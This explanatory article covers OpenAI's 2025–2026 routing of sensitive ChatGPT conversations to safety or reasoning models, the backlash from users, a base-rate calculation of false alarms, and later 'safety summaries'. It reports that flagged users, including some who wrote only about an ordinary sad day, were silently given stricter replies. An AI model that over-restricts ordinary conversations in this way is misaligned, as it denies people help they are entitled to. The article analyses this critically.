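A company with several models can send risky conversations to one that reasons for longer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI explained that these models spend longer considering the context, follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. It attributed this partly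 to deliberative alignment.

By the end of September, OpenAI was testing the system, and users had noticed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" from users of the older model GPT-4o. He said that the switch to another model was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users had identified a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" among those receiving the switched messages. It added that the original plan concerned acute distress, while Turley's statement covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. A user who wrote about an ordinary sad day could therefore get a reply from a different model without being told.

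ChatGPT's general router had already drawn complaints in August. One company founder told Fortune (2025) that routing feels "like magic" when it works and "broken" when it doesn't.

Routing by risk is harder to get right because the conversations that need it are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would catch 475 of the 500 with such signs and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so roughly 95% of the rerouted messages would be false alarms. This might be acceptable if rerouting only added a few seconds of thought, but it also changed the model, and with it the tone and strictness of the reply.

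On 3 October 2025, OpenAI switched these conversations to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, so that users in distress would get help sooner. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update had made the fast model perform "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on them, but the notes give no figures for the comparison. If the claim is right, training had made the extra thinking unnecessary, and in an urgent conversation a quick answer of the same quality is better.

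The published measurements don't isolate the effect of routing. OpenAI estimated in late October that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common across several areas of mental health, but it attributes this mainly to updating the default model. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable responses about severe mental illness and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. These figures compare models that were trained differently, so they don't measure the effect of thinking longer.

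In December 2025, OpenAI also removed the general router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally reduced the thinking time at a third setting too, and restored it in February. That month, OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, whose users had objected to the safety routing, from ChatGPT. The release notes up to August 2026 don't mention OpenAI sending distressed users to a reasoning model again.

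OpenAI has instead worked on giving the fast model more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. If a user wrote about wanting to die yesterday and asks about medicine doses today, the summary can give ChatGPT the relevant information from yesterday's conversation.

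In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates raised GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI designed the difficult cases used in the tests and doesn't give the rates before and after, so the improvement in everyday use is uncertain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so an error in one could lead ChatGPT to wrongly treat a later request as risky.
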